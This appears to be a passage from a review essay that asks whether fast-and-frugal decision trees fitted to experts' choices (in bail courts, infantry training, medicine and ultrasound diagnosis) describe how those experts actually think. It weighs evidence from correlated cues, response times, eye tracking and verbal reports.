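The fast-and-frugal tree performed best on every measure. The abstract describes all the effects as large, but by the article's classification they range from small to medium-large. The tree's clearest advantages were over the risk table, in memory and in time spent on feedback. The result for the number of trials is less certain. A comparison covering trials 40 to 60 narrowly missed overall significance, while one covering trials 40 to 55 reached it. The trial counts also omit more than 30 people whom the researchers excluded for never shortening their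 feedback time, which is a different measure from the number of trials they needed.

The short tree saves a modest amount of training time. By Keller and colleagues' averages, each person would save 65 seconds of feedback compared with the complete tree and 101 seconds compared with the table. For 5,000 soldiers, that comes to roughly 90 to 140 hours in total, less than the several hundred hours they suggest could be saved.

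The comparison aids were also longer than necessary. The complete tree includes every question, even when the answer cannot affect the decision, so anyone who notices this can shorten it. Eight users of the complete tree and nine users of the table reported condensing their aid into a single rule about a lone driver and one further sign of threat, compared with one user of the short tree. The experiment is good evidence that leaving out redundant questions helps people learn a rule, but it did not compare a tree with a tally or a one-sentence rule, either of which might be just as easy to remember.

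### Experts, novices and other professions

Outside courts, medicine and the army, there is little evidence. In 2008 Katsikopoulos and colleagues wrote that researchers had rarely applied fast-and-frugal heuristics to important professional decisions. They named three exceptions, including the bail and coronary care studies. Banks and colleagues add a 2011 study of engineers that compared matching heuristics with the lens model.

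If simple rules come with experience, they should fit experts better than beginners. A 2009 study by Garcia-Retamero and Dhami, cited by Banks and colleagues, found that a fast-and-frugal heuristic did predict experts' choices better than novices'. Experts might have learned which cue to check first, or they might just answer more consistently. Fitting a compensatory model to both groups as well would show whether the better fit to experts is specific to the heuristic.

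Research on criminal investigation has tested simple rules by teaching them to beginners. In a 2004 study by Snook, Taylor and Bennell, people with no experience in the field learned two heuristics for predicting where an offender could be found, and their predictions improved significantly. Banks and colleagues point out that this shows only that using a rule is better than knowing nothing about the subject. It does not show that investigators already use such a rule, or that they would do better with it.

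The table sets the infantry study beside those from the courts. It gives the percentage of decisions that each model matched, and only the infantry study lacks a testing set:

| Domain | Criterion | Cases | Rival model | Training set: heuristic / rival | Testing set: heuristic / rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, on paper | one magistrate's decision, punitive or not | 34 per magistrate | Franklin's rule | 74.0 / 73.6 | 65.6 / 59.3 |
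| Bail, Court A | the court's decision, punitive or not | 159 for the court | Franklin's rule | 95.4 / 89.1 | 91.8 / 86.3 |
| Bail, Court B | the court's decision, punitive or not | 183 for the court | Franklin's rule | 91.6 / 82.3 | 85.4 / 73.4 |
| Traffic court | sentence above or below the median | 351 and 288 per judge | weighted sums | – | about 60 / about 60 |
| Infantry | average rating by six trainers, in three bands | 32 per trainer | none | 78 to 97 / – | no testing set |

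## Whether a tree that predicts an expert describes the expert's thinking

A tree can predict an expert's decisions even if the expert never goes through its questions. Hoffman made this point about mathematical models of judgement in general, in the 1960 article that introduced the word "paramorphic". He imagined a judge whose ratings can be predicted closely from two scores, X and Y. The formulas X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predict the ratings equally well, because they are equal whenever the sum is not negative. Nobody could therefore tell from the ratings whether the judge squares anything, even if the predictions were perfect.

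The word "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but optical tests show that their crystals differ. Hoffman compared a model of judgement to the formula, which is correct but leaves out the crystal structure. He did not regard this omission as a defect, because by "mental process" he meant only the mathematical relation between information and judgement.

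That is a reasonable position for anyone who only wants to forecast decisions. Supporters of fast-and-frugal heuristics usually also want to describe how people make them. Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out that such a heuristic specifies how a person searches for information, when they stop searching and how they decide from what they have found. The heuristic can predict an expert's decisions correctly even if any of these claims is false of that expert.

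### Correlated cues

Suppose again that a doctor decides on referrals from cues A, B and C. One tree refers patients who have A, or both B and C. A rule that counts the cues and refers patients with at least two makes the same decisions, except that it doesn't refer patients who have A alone.

How often such a patient occurs depends on how strongly the cues are correlated. In the table, each cue is present in half the patients. A correlation of 0.6 means that all three cues are present or absent together in 60% of patients and vary independently in the other 40%.

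| Correlation between cues | Patients with only A | Chance that 20 testing cases include none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 5.0% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 1.3% | 78% |

Symptoms of the same illness tend to occur together, so the lower rows are realistic. A testing set guards against overfitting, but it does not help distinguish the tree from the sum, because it normally has the same correlations as the training set. If the doctor always uses the sum but slips in 10% of cases, then at a correlation of 0.6 the sum matches 90% of decisions in the long run and the tree 86%, a difference of less than one case in a testing set of 20.

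When cues are correlated, the model can also include a cue that the expert ignored. Hoffman considered a judge who estimates pupils' intelligence after seeing their school ratings and their fathers' IQs. If the judge uses only the school rating, a regression will on average give the father's IQ no weight, because it adds nothing once the school rating is in the equation. The tree-building method ifan scores each cue separately, so it can still include the father's IQ. If school rating and father's IQ are each high for half the pupils and agree for 80% of them, the father's IQ alone has a balanced accuracy of about 0.80 and could easily come second in the tree.

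Phillips and colleagues, who developed the FFTrees software, warn that a tree fitted to someone's decisions may contain cues that the person never took in, or put the cues in an order that makes no psychological sense. They accept that successful prediction may be necessary for a model of the decision process, but say it is not sufficient. They support using trees to model individual decisions, provided that researchers look for additional evidence.

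### Choosing cases on which the models disagree

A researcher who writes the cases can include as many patients with only A as the comparison needs. At a correlation of 0.6, the researcher would need about 200 ordinary cases to get ten such patients. If doctors slip 10% of the time, one who uses the sum will refuse about nine of the ten, while one who follows the tree will refer about nine. The chance that either doctor slips on five or more is below 0.2%. The researcher has to vary the patients' other details and mix them with ordinary cases, or the doctor will notice the repetition.

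If the doctor refuses the patients with only A, this tree is wrong, but the doctor might be following another one, such as a tree with a negative exit at A. The researcher needs all three profiles with one cue present and all three with two cues present to rule out every tree on these three cues. A doctor who refuses every patient with one cue and refers every patient with two is using a rule that no fast-and-frugal tree can express.

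Choosing cases in this way conflicts with another aim of judgement analysis. The Brunswik Society (2022) notes that researchers who use paper cases have emphasised statistical representativeness, especially realistic correlations between cues. Few cases in a representative set separate the models, but choosing cases because the models disagree brings in patients whom the doctor seldom meets. The doctor may suspect a recording error in such a patient, or think harder than usual. It therefore makes sense to use a representative set to measure how well each model predicts and a chosen set to compare the models. Making the cues uncorrelated, as in the paper study of bail, is a partial solution, which in the example raises the share of informative patients from 5% to 12.5%.

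Even chosen cases can't separate a tree from a weighted sum that always gives the same answers, and every tree has such a sum.

Finding that a mixture of models predicts best does not settle the matter either. In *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?*, Borukhson, Lorenz-Spreen and Ragni (2022) compared models of how 3,794 people judged news headlines. Pairs of models predicted individuals' answers significantly better than single models did, which Borukhson and colleagues took as a sign of an "adaptive toolbox", a repertoire of simple rules from which people choose. But a person who always weighs two considerations together would also be easier to predict with two models than with one. The researchers also fitted and tested their models on the same answers, which favours more flexible models.

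### Arguments for and against trees as accounts of thinking

The main argument for trees is that people have little time and limited attention. Katsikopoulos and colleagues quote the psychologist Paul Meehl, who observed in 1954 that a clinician cannot put a patient into suspended animation for 48 hours in the middle of an interview to do calculations. Someone using a tree considers only one cue at a time, does no arithmetic and can often decide early. In the laboratory studies that Katsikopoulos and colleagues review, people relied more on Take The Best when they were under time pressure, or when information was costly to look up or hard to retrieve from memory. For professionals, however, the review found only indirect evidence in 2008, namely that their decisions often matched the heuristics' predictions.

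This argument assumes that combining cues takes effort. That is true of conscious arithmetic, but people may also combine information automatically, much as they recognise a face without adding up its features. An expert who has seen thousands of cases may do this particularly well.

Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested a theory of this kind. The theory represents the cues and the options as points in a network, which activate or inhibit one another until the network settles on one option and the evidence that supports it. All the cues act at once, so there is no order of search and no early stop. The theory also predicts that an additional piece of information can speed up a decision if it fits well with the rest, whereas each additional step in a step-by-step rule adds time.

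### Response times

If an expert works through a tree, decisions that depend on questions lower down should take longer. Phillips and colleagues suggest this as a test, and it can reveal an order of questions that the decisions alone cannot.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe a tree that paediatricians designed to help decide which children with pneumonia should receive macrolides, a type of antibiotic. The first question is whether the fever has lasted more than two days, and the second is whether the child is over three years old. A child gets macrolides only if both answers are yes, so reversing the order of the questions would not change any decision. But a doctor who starts with the fever should decide faster about a seven-year-old who became feverish yesterday than about a two-year-old who has been feverish for a week. A doctor who starts with age should decide faster about the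 two-year-old, and one who weighs both facts together should take about the same time for each child.

Researchers used an invented murder case to look for a similar pattern in Take The Best. Participants memorised four facts about each of ten suspects, such as the breed of the suspect's dog. They then learned how many witnesses supported each clue, and decided from memory which of two suspects was the likelier murderer. The researchers worked out each person's strategy from the choices alone, then compared it with the response times.

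Of 415 participants in five experiments, 198 chose as if they were using Take The Best. Their decisions took about 1.3 seconds longer for each additional clue they would have had to recall to find one that separated the suspects. For people whose choices fitted Franklin's rule, the increase was about 0.2 seconds and was not statistically significant. Pairs of suspects that required more clues were also more alike and therefore harder to separate, but for people whose choices fitted Take The Best, the number of clues had a larger effect on decision time than similarity did.

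In a sixth experiment, half of the 82 participants learned the clues in an order that differed from their importance. Five people chose as if they went through the clues in the order they had learned them, and their response times followed the same order. The evidence for one-at-a-time search is convincing because response times were not used to classify the strategies. However, it comes from volunteers choosing between pairs of imaginary suspects, not from experts deciding one case at a time.

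Forst and Glöckner obtained a different result. Their 128 participants each made 60 choices between two stocks. A table showed what four financial experts predicted for each stock and how often each expert had been right in the past. One group was told to decide quickly and intuitively, the other to reflect and take their time. Forst and Glöckner then checked which model best explained each person's choices, response times and confidence. The network model did so for most people in both groups. The instructions changed decision times substantially, but the people told to reflect were no more likely to use a step-by-step rule.

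The two results may differ because the murder-case participants had to recall each clue, while the stock-market participants could see everything at once. In one murder-case experiment that compared these conditions, Take The Best fitted 44% of those who decided from memory but only 20% of those who had the clues on the screen. This is a problem for judgement analysis, which normally gives experts complete case descriptions. A doctor who has to ask a question or order a test for each cue may well search in steps and stop early, but may take in a typed list of cues as a whole. A poor fit on paper cases is therefore weak evidence against tree-like decisions in the clinic.

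### Search records, eye movements and verbal reports

A more direct method is to hide the cues and record which ones the expert uncovers. Someone who follows a tree should uncover the cues in the tree's order and stop at the first exit. If a doctor uncovers every cue for every patient, the claim about early stopping is wrong, but the doctor might still base the decision on the first cue and check the others only to be thorough. Hiding the cues also makes each one slightly harder to obtain, which may itself shorten the search.

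Eye tracking avoids this problem because all the cues can stay visible, but people can look at a cue without using it. Forst and Glöckner cite a 2009 eye-tracking experiment by Horstmann and colleagues in which people told to deliberate mainly double-checked more. Instructions to calculate weighted sums changed the kind of pattern in how long people looked at things, but instructions to deliberate did not. This suggests that people who deliberate do not normally calculate weighted sums step by step, but it does not show that they follow a tree.

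Researchers can also ask experts to think aloud while deciding, or to explain their method in an interview. Forst and Glöckner avoided the think-aloud method because it may interfere with partly unconscious processes.

Hoffman describes a 1957 interview study by H. T. Martin, in which five counselling psychologists explained how they judged people's sociability from eight personality scores. One of them, Psychologist D, gave an intricate account in which some scores mattered mainly in pairs, and only if both were very high or very low. Hoffman turned this account into a formula whose predictions correlated 0.88 with D's judgements. A plain weighted sum of the eight scores reached 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. By his own argument, however, the better prediction does not prove that D added up the scores, and his formula may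 have been a poor translation of D's words.

Two other judges in Hoffman's article rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues, then divided 100 points among the cues to show how much each had mattered. A weighted sum predicted the first judge's ratings as well as that judge's consistency allowed, but the judge's points differed noticeably from the weights in the sum. The sum predicted the second judge's ratings less well, but that judge's points agreed closely with the weights. A model can therefore predict someone's judgements well and still conflict with that person's account of them, and we cannot tell from the conflict alone which is wrong.

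### Small trees for ultrasound examiners

A recent study of ultrasound examiners is unusually careful about the difference between prediction and process. Pillong, Walzer and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, examined how six people classified 149 lesions of the parotid, a salivary gland, as benign or malignant. Five were specialist doctors and one was a final-year medical student. Tissue analysis later showed that 47 of the lesions were malignant. For each examiner, the researchers fitted an ordinary decision tree to the examiner's classifications and pruned it. The pruned trees used only one or two of the ten available cues. To check how stable the trees were, the researchers repeated the fitting five times per examiner, leaving out a different fifth of the cases each time:

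| Examiner | Cues in the pruned tree | Repeat trees that began with the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | history of tumours | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | history of tumours | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | sharpness of the lesion's boundary | 5 of 5 |
| 4 | boundary, then history of tumours | 4 of 5 |
| 5 | boundary, then history of tumours | 5 of 5 |
| 6 | boundary, then history of tumours | 5 of 5 |

The remaining eight repeat trees all began with the history of tumours. Pillong and colleagues call the trees approximations of observable behaviour, and state that they do not establish the order in which the examiners considered the cues or whether they stopped searching early. They therefore do not conclude that Examiner 1 asks only about previous tumours, or that Examiner 4 checks the boundary first. The study included no eye tracking or verbal reports.

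The published counts support the caution about Examiner 1. A history of tumours was present in 25 of the 47 patients with malignant lesions and 10 of the 102 with benign ones. Examiner 1 recognised 34 of the malignant lesions, so at least nine were in the 22 patients without such a history. The examiner also called 15 benign lesions malignant. Among patients with no history of tumours, Examiner 1 therefore answered "malignant" for at least 41% of the malignant lesions and at most 16% of the benign ones. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the examiner almost certainly used information that the one-cue tree leaves out.

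The two-cue trees are also weak evidence about the order in which an expert considers the cues. If an unclear boundary and a history of tumours both lead to the answer "malignant", as one would expect, the tree gives the same answers whichever cue comes first.

The choice of cues is also hard to interpret. The examiners knew each patient's age, but the researchers did not give it to the tree-building software, so no tree could show whether an examiner used it. The examiners also rated the boundaries themselves, and someone who already suspects cancer may be more likely to call a boundary unclear. Finally, the boundary was the image feature most strongly associated with actual malignancy, and the history of tumours was the most strongly associated categorical cue. Anyone who classifies lesions fairly accurately, by whatever method, will make decisions that correlate with these cues. A tree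 fitted to those decisions may therefore contain these cues because they are good signs of cancer, even if the examiner relied mainly on something else.

### The difficulty of finding a good tree

A tree is appealing as an account of thinking partly because it is easy to apply. But someone first has to find a good tree, and Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) argue in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* that this is much harder than applying one.

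In one definition, a toolbox consists of several fast-and-frugal trees and another tree that selects which one to use. Each situation has certain features, and only some actions are satisfactory in it. The problem is to find a toolbox that chooses satisfactory actions often enough.

Rich and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable, even if the toolbox only has to be adequate. The large number of possible trees is not enough to make it intractable. Twenty numbers can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, yet sorting them is quick because there is a shortcut. For toolboxes, no known shortcut works in every environment. The result applies to both learning and evolution, and it holds under several assumptions that might have made the problem easier, such as that the toolbox developed along with its environment.

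Rich and colleagues conclude that the existence of such a toolbox needs an explanation, which a general appeal to evolution or learning does not provide. They do not conclude that people lack the toolbox. The result also does not favour the idea that people weigh all the evidence, since exact probabilistic reasoning is intractable too.

The proof concerns a guarantee for toolboxes in general. An expert who makes one routine decision has a much smaller problem, and ranking the cues separately often produces a good tree. But this method requires the expert to know which past decisions were right, and clinicians often don't find out. An expert can also adopt a rule from colleagues or a written guideline, in which case whoever devised the rule had to solve the problem.
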